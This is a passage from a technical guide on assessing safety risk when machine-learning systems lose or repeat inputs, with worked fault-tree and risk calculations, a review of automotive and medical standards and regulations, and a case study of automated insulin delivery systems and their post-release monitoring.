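A protective device can also fail without anyone noticing. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) gives an example in which sensors fail 5 times in 100 million hours and engineers test them every four years. On average, a failed sensor goes unnoticed for two years, so each sensor is not working about 0.09% of the time (half the failure rate multiplied by the interval between tests). The same formula applies to a gap monitor. If it breaks down once in 10,000 hours and a mechanic checks it every 200 hours, it has an unnoticed fault 1% of the time.

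### Severity, exposure and controllability

The automotive standard ISO 26262 uses a table to combine classes for severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C) into an integrity level from A to D, which determines how strict the development process must be. Below level A, ordinary quality management is enough.

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety process behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in traffic jams. In one example, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane. A crash could kill (S3), the situation is fairly rare (E2), and nobody else can prevent the crash (C3), which gives level B.

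Because exposure refers to the situation and not to the fault, a camera that fails every day gets the same level as one that fails every ten years. The level expresses how dependable the car has to be, and an assessor must still compare that requirement with the measured gap rate. Werling and colleagues also deliberately leave out what caused the car's behaviour, to keep the analysis manageable. Rain, for example, can make a failure to brake more likely, but it doesn't change the consequences they consider at this stage. As a result, the analysis alone will not show that a missing input could have caused the behaviour.

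The monitor can affect the rating through controllability. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) assign class C3 to perception results that arrive too late for the car to brake or steer, because the driver cannot take over in time. A lower class might be justified if a monitor warned of missing images early enough, but an undetected frozen image would remain in C3.

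Werling and colleagues note that the separate classes give only a rough estimate, because the required level should depend on the combined effect. They therefore add a calculation, using a deliberately simplified example in which the partly blocked lane occurs once in 50 hours and one crash in ten is fatal. A car that never reacted would cause 2 fatal crashes per 1,000 hours. To cause no more than one fatal crash per billion hours, the car may fail in at most 5 of every 10 million such encounters.

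### Harm without a broken part

Analysts use the methods above mostly to find something that fails. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) also covers accidents in which every part works as specified but the parts interact unsafely (*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, 2025). Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, draw the control loops, examine how each control action could be unsafe, and look for possible causes. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which adapts STPA to machine learning, analysts check whether an action could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped too early.

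For the car's brake command, a gap in the images could have these effects:

- The car doesn't brake, because the software repeats an old image of an empty road.
- It brakes for nothing, because the model takes the filler image for an obstacle.
- It brakes too late, because the monitor waits two seconds before it declares the camera lost.
- It releases the brake too early, because the images stop during braking and the model no longer finds the person.

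A team that applied guide words only to the flow of images might miss the early release, which depends on what the car is doing when the gap begins. All four can happen even when the software meets its specification.

STPA also includes people. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists problems for human operators, including missing, delayed or unclear feedback and a mistaken idea of how the system behaves. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars asked for confirmation as designed, and a backlog formed. An analyst who had asked what would happen if permission to proceed came late might have foreseen it.

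*RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, notes that the method considers the worst case. The method therefore does not give the probability of any of these events, but an assessor can add the scenarios it finds to a fault tree and estimate their probabilities there.

### From a safety target to a model's miss rate

A fault tree that contains a learned model needs a failure probability for that model. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) instead derives the highest failure probability that a safety target allows. Its example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Pilots also watch for these signs, so a failure counts as minor and may occur up to once in 1,000 flight hours. Pai divides this target among the parts of the system and allows the sign detector to miss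 a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

The detector examines 12 images during each approach, and the system confirms a sign if at least 6 of them show one. It therefore fails if the model misses the sign in 7 or more images. If the model misses it in each image with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

Σ (12 choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12.

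The formula reaches the limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 when the model's miss rate per image is p ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at p = 0.1, or one missed image in ten, where the formula gives one missed sign in 20,000.

The calculation assumes that the camera works and that the data arrive uncorrupted and in the correct order. Without this assumption, the same formula gives very different results. The table counts a missing image as a miss:

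| Images during the approach | Probability of no warning |
|---|---|
| 12 fresh images | 0.005% |
| 8 fresh images, 4 missing | 3.8% |
| One image of the sign, repeated 12 times | 10% |
| 5 fresh images or fewer | 100% |

The repeated image is so harmful because the network always returns the same answer to the same input. Twelve copies of one image therefore give it one chance to find the sign instead of twelve. If the image froze before the sign came into view, the system would fail every time.

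The missing-input branch belongs directly under the event "failure to confirm the sign", where an OR gate would join two causes. The first is that the model misses the sign in complete data, which Pai's formula covers. The second requires three conditions, joined by an AND gate: images are missing or repeated, the model can't confirm the sign from the remaining images, and no monitor detects the gap. If a monitor detects the gap, the crew knows the warning is unavailable, and the event belongs in the analysis of a lost warning function. Pai's tree already has a box for other hardware failures, so the analyst must avoid counting a broken camera twice.

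With fresh images, the model accounts for 0.5 of the 2 failures allowed in 10,000 operations, leaving 1.5 for gaps. If every gap lasted for the whole approach and there were no monitor, gaps could affect no more than about one approach in 6,700. Pai suggests, as future work, dividing the permitted error between abnormal inputs and ordinary mistakes, which would allow a separate branch for gaps.

The formula also treats the 12 images as independent, although successive images of one sign look alike. Pai acknowledges this and argues that the assumption is acceptable for setting a requirement but not for testing whether the system meets it. A model that misses one image in ten on average could be missing every image of one sign in ten. It would meet the requirement for single images but fail on 10% of approaches, so the test has to use whole sequences.

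### A worked risk calculation

For the car, the missing-input branch of the fault tree might contain these invented numbers:

| Event | Value | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| The images stop | 0.02 per hour | logs |
| A situation that needs braking occurs during the gap | 0.01 | traffic data and gap length |
| The model misses it | 0.30 | tests with the images removed |
| The monitor misses the gap | 0.05 | tests with simulated gaps |
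| Other safeguards, such as the driver, fail | 0.1 | driving studies |

The risk is the product,

0.02 × 0.01 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0000003 per hour,

or 3 in 10 million. This assumes that a gap does no harm once the monitor has detected it, which is true only if the fallback works.

The first number is a rate, and the others are probabilities. The risk also depends on how long a gap lasts, so it would be a mistake to multiply the rate of gaps by the rate of dangerous situations. If such situations arise 3.6 times an hour, the probability that a ten-second gap contains one is about 3.6 × 10/3,600, or 0.01. For a one-minute gap the probability is about 0.06, which makes the risk six times as high.

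This risk would barely change the average miss rate. At 0.02 camera gaps an hour, ten-second gaps take up on average 0.2 seconds of each hour, or 0.0056% of driving time. If the model misses 1% of situations with a working camera and 30% without it, the gaps raise the overall miss rate from 1% to 1.0016%.

With such a model, gaps would add very little to the total risk. Its ordinary misses, with the same safeguards, would cause 3.6 × 0.01 × 0.1 failures an hour, or 3.6 per 1,000 hours, 12,000 times the risk from gaps. The two risks are equal when the model misses one situation in 1.2 million with a working camera. Werling and colleagues' limit for the blocked lane is even stricter, at one failure in 2 million encounters. The better the model is with complete inputs, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from gaps.

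### When the events depend on each other

Each probability in the product must be conditional on the earlier events. The 0.05 probability that the monitor misses a gap may come from tests in which only the camera failed. If a shared fault, such as a failing power supply, raises it to 0.5, the risk becomes 3 in 1 million per hour, ten times as high. If instead only one gap in ten comes from a power failure, but that failure always disables the monitor too, the average probability of a missed gap is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.145, and the risk nearly triples.

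Conditions outside the car can have the same effect. Werling and colleagues give the example of rain, which shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance. Suppose a tenth of the gaps occur in heavy rain, when the model misses 90% of situations and the other safeguards fail half the time. In dry weather the figures are 23% and 5.6%, so the averages are still 0.30 and 0.1. Multiplying the averages gives 0.03, but the true probability that both fail is 0.057, almost twice as high.

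Assuming independence can also make a design look much safer than anyone has shown it to be. In another example from Werling and colleagues, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors missed 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If the misses are independent, the car fails to brake in about 1.1 of 100,000 encounters, and demonstrating this rate on the complete system would have taken about 100,000 successful stops. But if fog blinds two of the sensors in one encounter out of 10,000, the real rate is about ten times higher, and a test with 1,000 encounters would probably not include such a case.

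### Uncertain numbers

For rare failures, Werling and colleagues estimate the probability as (failures + 1)/(trials + 2), so that a component with no observed failures doesn't get a probability of zero. A monitor that detected all 18 simulated gaps would get 0.05, which mainly reflects how few tests there were. If it detected the next 180 gaps as well, the estimate would fall to 0.005, and the calculated risk would also fall by a factor of ten.

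If each of the five numbers in the product could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true risk could be 32 times the calculated one, but only if all five were too low, which is unlikely. For unrelated errors, the usual method is to add the squares of their logarithms and take the square root of the sum, which gives a combined factor of 2 to the power √5, or about 4.7. The risk then probably lies between 0.6 and 14 in 10 million per hour, and a report should give this range along with the estimate.

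For more complicated cases, Werling and colleagues use simulation. They draw a value for every uncertain quantity, including those that depend on each other, calculate the resulting crash, and repeat this many times. A sensitivity analysis then identifies the quantities that matter most. In the blocked-lane example, the car's own speed dominated the risk, and more accurate braking would hardly have reduced it. The remedy was therefore to limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

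### Weighting by severity

The result of 3 in 10 million counts failures, and these can end very differently. If a car travels at speed v₀ and brakes with deceleration a over the last d metres, it hits the obstacle at

v = √(v₀² − 2ad).

At 50 km/h and a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs about 14 metres to stop. If it starts braking 10 metres from a person, it hits them at 26 km/h. If it starts 5 metres away, it hits them at 40 km/h. If the model receives no images during the whole approach, the car may not brake at all. Injury statistics from ordinary accidents, in which many drivers brake before impact, would therefore understate the harm from such a long gap.

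Werling and colleagues calculate separate rates for injuries that are at least light, at least severe, and fatal. A single weighted total would be shorter but can hide a change for the worse. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, a design that causes 100 light injuries, 10 severe injuries and 1 death scores 300, the same as a design that causes 3 deaths and no other injuries.

### Whether such probabilities are credible

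Engineers have long disagreed about whether software can have a failure probability. Unlike a brake hose, which wears out at some rate, a program without random steps always returns the same output for the same input. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of such software because they would need exorbitant amounts of testing. By the rule of three, showing that the car's risk is below 3 in 10 million per hour would take 10 million hours without a failure, or more than 1,100 years of continuous driving by one car.

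Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject the idea that software fails at random the way hardware does. They argue that the usual statistical techniques rest on unwarranted assumptions and lead to overly optimistic failure rates. The general industrial standard IEC 61508 accepts such techniques, but the aviation standard DO-178C does not.

Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that Daniels and Tudor criticise a model that requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure, but their examples break these conditions. The examples therefore don't show that the model is flawed. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, by Littlewood and Strigini, also disputes the paper.

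Pai's justification applies to learned models in particular. The network itself is predictable but the images it will receive are not, so its failure probability is the share of those images that it gets wrong. This is a good answer to the objection that programs do not fail at random. Because the probability depends on the inputs as well as the model, a missingness shift can change it even if the model stays the same.

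Kaindl and Kramer (2020) suggest in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* that learned components could one day have better safety evidence than ordinary software. Learning theory provides upper bounds on a model's error on new data, and engineers could use these in a hazard analysis. But they acknowledge that a promising bound for deep networks was still orders of magnitude away from the measured error. Such bounds also assume that the data in use resemble the training data.

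Werling and colleagues take a middle position, quantifying the errors of sensors and perception models but not programming mistakes. They see no broadly accepted statistical method for programming mistakes, so they rely on strict development rules instead. They argue that even approximate numbers often lead to more consistent decisions than purely qualitative judgements.

The case for quantifying risk is stronger for missing inputs than for software in general, because an assessor can create a gap whenever one is needed. Tests can measure the 0.30 and the 0.05 in a few hundred trials, so only the rates of gaps and dangerous situations have to come from field data. The calculation requires much less testing than 10 million hours of driving because it assumes that the failures are independent, but that assumption is its weak point.

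The assessor can test part of this assumption by creating gaps in the input data of the complete car while the monitor is running. If the model and the monitor fail independently, both should fail in 1.5% of dangerous situations, or about 3 of 200 trials. If a shared fault raises the monitor's failure rate to one half, both should fail in about 30 of the 200. This works only if the test causes the gap in the same way as the real fault. Cutting the power to the camera shows whether the monitor fails too, but deleting images from a recording can't show this because it leaves the monitor's power supply intact.

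## Judging whether the risk is acceptable and checking it after release

The car's estimated risk was 3 in 10 million per hour, with a probable range from 0.6 to 14 in 10 million. If the manufacturer had set a limit of 10 in 10 million, the estimate would be below it but the top of the range would be above it, so the manufacturer would need better data before claiming to meet the limit. A rate per hour can also make a risk look smaller than it is. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 400 hours a year covers 40 million hours, and at the estimated rate it would have 12 failures a year.

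The manufacturer should choose the limit before seeing the results. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, suggest one way to do this for a stop-sign detector. They divide the number of signs a careful and competent driver would miss per 1,000 miles by the number of signs in that distance, which gives the permissible probability of missing any one sign.

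### Legal duties

In the European Union, the main rule is Article 15 of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*. High-risk AI systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. They must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical limit for accuracy, for the loss of accuracy when an input is missing, or for how long a gap in the data may last.

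These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The regulation also narrows the term "safety component", which helps decide whether a system is high-risk, to exclude models intended only to improve performance or convenience. Article 15 largely does not apply to cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle-approval law.

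Some binding US rules for medical devices are more specific. Federal regulations for glucose sensors that supply data to other devices (21 CFR 862.1355) require the manufacturer to show, with 95% confidence, that more than 87% of readings are within 20% of the true blood value. They also forbid clinically significant gaps in the data that would prevent a connected device from working as intended, but set no numerical limit on their length.

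### Standards and advice

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance called *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that manufacturers describe a model's inputs, test performance in subgroups and plan how to monitor the device after release. FDA guidance is not binding, even when final, and manufacturers can meet the legal requirements in other ways. Because drafts change, manufacturers should check the FDA's website for the current version before relying on a recommendation.

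Standards from ISO, the international standards body, are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the car is broken, such as those from a system that cannot cope with variations in its sensor inputs. ISO 26262 covers hazards from broken parts and defines the ratings for severity, exposure and controllability.

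If a loose connector causes a camera image to go missing, the connector is a fault under ISO 26262, while the detector's inability to work with the lidar alone is arguably an insufficiency under ISO 21448. If separate teams handle the two standards, each may assume that the other has tested the combination. Work on a new edition of ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

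ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers random hardware errors as well as insufficient outputs, so it may suit the combined case better. But it states that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible, because AI has so many uses in cars and changes so quickly. It calls instead for an argument specific to each project. ISO lists this document, too, as due for revision.

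*Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, explains how to build such an argument for a machine-learning component, from the safety requirements to deployment. Paterson and colleagues advise combining it with guidance for the whole system, such as *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026).

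Under AMLAS, each project sets its own performance thresholds. In the stop-sign example, the detector must find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames and report a false one in fewer than 1% of frames. It must also keep a mean average precision of at least 0.90 under varying rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. These conditions don't include missing or frozen frames, so a team could meet every requirement in the example without testing a gap. A reviewer should ask for gaps as an additional condition.

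### What a reviewer should ask for

A yes-or-no checklist will not reveal such an omission. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a list of evidence for the European rule, includes robustness test reports under difficult or imperfect conditions. A team that had tested only blurred images could truthfully tick that box. The reviewer needs to see the evidence itself:

| Evidence | A good answer includes | A weak answer |
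|---|---|---|
| Input inventory | each input's source, path to the model, age limit and ways of failing | a list of sensors, without the software between them and the model |
| Rates with uncertainty | counts, hours observed, gap lengths, upper bounds and who did the counting | "5% missing", or "no failures seen" without the hours |
| Tests by observation pattern | the error and number of cases for each likely combination of missing inputs | one average over randomly hidden values |
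| Most harmful errors | missed cases in the most severe class, with counts | overall accuracy or AUROC |
| Fallback tests | trials on the complete system, from the start of the gap until it is safe | "the system alerts the operator" |
| Common-cause analysis | shared power, networks and software, and tests that disable them | "the sensors are redundant" |
| Limits of use | the patterns and gap lengths for which the system must stop, and what enforces them | "users should exercise judgement" |

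A weak answer may be true but too vague for the reviewer to assess. "The system alerts the operator" could describe a good design, but the reviewer can't tell whether the alert arrives in time or what happens if the operator is dealing with ten other alerts.

The items also have to be consistent with each other. If the inventory includes gaps of up to an hour but the fallback test lasted five minutes, each document may look complete even though nobody has tested gaps longer than five minutes. The reviewer can check for this by following one input through the whole file, because if a step is missing, part of the risk calculation is a guess. For a camera, the steps are its longest recorded gap, the test that covers that gap, the resulting missed detections, and the command the car received during the gap.

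### A complete case: automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness within hours, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Doctors usually aim for a glucose level between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

An automated insulin delivery system consists of a sensor under the skin, an insulin pump and a control program. The sensor typically sends a reading every five minutes. The program uses recent readings and insulin doses to predict glucose levels, then raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin. Some systems also give extra doses to correct high glucose. In most of them, the user still has to announce meals.

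#### When readings stop

The control program has no harmless command to fall back on. Stopping insulin for many hours risks ketoacidosis, while continuing a high dose risks low glucose. According to their manufacturers' instructions, three common systems therefore return to a moderate background rate:

| System | Response when readings stop |
|---|---|
| Tandem Control-IQ | after 20 minutes, it returns to the rate programmed for the user |
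| Omnipod 5 | after 20 minutes, it gives the lower of the programmed rate and the rate it has adapted to the user |
| MiniMed 780G | it gives a fixed safe rate for up to four hours, then leaves automatic mode |

The twenty-minute time-out is a compromise. If glucose is at 120 mg/dL when the readings stop and keeps falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, it will reach 80 mg/dL in that time. Insulin that the pump has already delivered keeps working for hours, so reducing the delivery rate then may come too late to prevent low glucose. A shorter time-out would reduce this risk but would also interrupt automatic control whenever someone lies on the transmitter or leaves the pump in another room.

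#### How often automatic control is off

In a six-month trial of Control-IQ, Brown and colleagues (2019) found that the median user had automatic control switched on and working 90% of the time. Breton and Kovatchev (2021) reported a median of 94.2% among 9,451 people who had used the system for a year. The remaining 5.8% is about 84 minutes a day. Some of this was planned, since the sensor common at the time needed two hours to warm up every ten days, or 12 minutes a day on average.

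These figures combine lost signals with warm-up periods and times when users switched the system off, and they don't include gap lengths. An average of 84 minutes a day could mean many short interruptions or a whole night without readings every week. The second study also left out people who stopped using the system within the year, who may have stopped because of frequent interruptions. A reviewer should therefore ask the manufacturer for the distribution of gap lengths, by day and by night.

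#### Wrong readings

A wrong reading can do more harm than a missing one, because the program acts on it. Suppose a user's glucose is at its target of 110 mg/dL, but the sensor reads 200. One unit of insulin lowers this user's glucose by 50 mg/dL, so a full correction would be (200 − 110)/50 = 1.8 units. If the program gives 60% of that as a precaution, the user gets 1.08 units and their glucose falls by 54 mg/dL, to a dangerous 56. If the reading had been missing, the program would have given no correction.

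In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors could report falsely low values over extended periods, which might lead users to eat too much or skip insulin. The company had received reports of 736 serious adverse events and seven deaths possibly linked to the problem. Checking that readings were present and recent would not have detected it, because they kept arriving on time.

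In another recall, from 2024, a version of Tandem's iPhone app repeatedly crashed and restarted, which drained the pump's battery and could stop insulin delivery. The FDA's notice listed 224 injuries and no deaths. An inventory limited to sensor data would have missed this fault, because it could occur while the sensor was working perfectly.

Neither set of reports can give a failure rate, because users do not report every event, a report does not prove that the device caused the harm, and the total hours of use are missing. Ordinary signal loss is probably under-represented. A user who wakes with high glucose after a night without readings may see no defect to report, because the system worked as its instructions describe.

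#### Control algorithms and learned models

Control-IQ and Omnipod 5 use control algorithms that engineers designed around a model of how insulin affects glucose. They adapt some settings to the user, but they are not neural networks that learned to choose doses from examples. Their record is therefore evidence about fallbacks and sensors, but it provides little evidence about how a learned controller would respond to a gap in the data.

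Kovatchev and colleagues tested such a controller in *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas* (2024). They trained a network to imitate an existing control algorithm and compared the two in 15 adults. Glucose was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original. This is encouraging for normal operation, but a short trial with 15 people can't show that the two also agree during rare gaps. A manufacturer that replaces one with the other should repeat every gap test, even if the sensor, pump and fallback stay the same.

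### Monitoring after release

The tests before release rest on assumptions about how inputs fail, and monitoring has to check whether those assumptions still hold. Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring compares the component's performance with its requirements while it runs, so that the system can switch to a fallback. Offline monitoring looks for changes that make the requirements themselves unsuitable. In a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis, deployment revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The model could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue.

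For missing inputs, a monitoring plan should record four things:

- **Gaps:** how often each input fails, for how long, and together with which others.
- **Performance:** the error for each observation pattern, once the true outcomes are known.
- **Fallback use:** how often the system switches, how long it stays there and how it returns.
- **Near misses:** gaps that coincided with a dangerous situation but caused no harm.

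A fall in fallback use may mean that the connection has improved or that the gap monitor has failed. If a monitor that normally triggers 50 times a week stops triggering, comparing its count with an independent count of gaps, such as one from the sensor's own frame counter, will show which has happened.

Near misses provide evidence much sooner than accidents. In the car example, images are missing when the car needs to brake about twice in 10,000 hours. The fleet of 100,000 cars would have about 670 such cases a month but only one accident. As in the test with deliberately created gaps, the model and the gap monitor should both fail in about 10 of the 670 cases if they fail independently, and in about 100 if a shared power fault disables the monitor half the time. With the shared fault, three days of complete logs would contain about 10 double failures instead of one, enough to show that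 the failures are not independent. Accident counts would take about a month to show the same contrast, because the driver or another safeguard prevents an accident in nine of ten double failures.

#### Delayed and missing outcomes

Monitoring cannot measure accuracy until the true outcome is known. The National Academies note that this takes only a few seconds for a car that predicts where pedestrians will walk. It takes three months for a model that predicts death within 90 days of an operation. If a laboratory renames a test on 1 January and the model loses that input for 20 patients a day, the model will have made 1,800 predictions without the test by the time the first patient's outcome is due. The daily count of missing values recommended earlier would reveal the fault on 2 January.

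Outcomes can also be missing for the same reason as inputs. Suppose 1,000 patients have a blood test, 50 develop a complication, and the hospital records all 50 cases. Another 200 have no test, and 30 develop the complication, but 18 of those 30 go to a different hospital, so only 12 are recorded. The records show a rate of 5% with the test and 6% without it, although the true rate without it is 15%. A model that gives untested patients a risk of 6% would look well calibrated. The hospital would have to link its records with those of other hospitals, or follow up a random sample of untested patients, to find the error.

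Treatment can distort the comparison too. If a doctor acts on a high predicted risk and prevents the complication, a correct warning will look like a false alarm in the records. Monitoring should therefore record what staff did after each prediction, as well as the outcome.

#### Changes that require a new test

The National Academies include the documentation of all changes, even maintenance, in a functional safety assessment. Some changes also make earlier gap tests invalid:

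| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The team retrains the model | all tests by observation pattern |
| Someone changes a filler, a missing-value code or a software library | the trace from the source to the final output, then the pattern tests |
| A supplier replaces a sensor or updates its firmware | time-outs, frozen-reading checks and fallback tests |
| Gaps become longer or more frequent than those tested | pattern tests with the new gaps, and the risk calculation |
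| Two inputs start to share power, a network or a data source | common-cause analysis and joint failure tests |
| The system moves to a new hospital, route or group of users | the inventory and rates, then any test they affect |
| The fleet grows or the support staff shrinks | the capacity of the fallback when many units need help |

Developers may need to verify a model again even after a software change that looks minor. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a model that developers build with one library and then convert for a lighter one on the device in the car. They recommend repeating the verification on that device because the conversion reduces the precision of the model's weights. The repeated tests should include empty inputs, since the lighter library may also handle missing values differently.

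The plan should state how large a change in the missing rate calls for a new test. If a field is normally missing for 10% of 1,000 patients a day, and the gaps are independent, chance alone will typically move the daily figure by about one percentage point. A day at 13% is therefore worth investigating. If the figure stays there, the team should repeat the risk calculation, even if the model's average accuracy has not changed.

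In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will test them. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. If the manufacturer expects to retrain the model, the plan should include the tests on data with gaps and the results that would stop an update. Otherwise an update could pass every agreed test on complete data but perform worse than the previous version when an input is missing.
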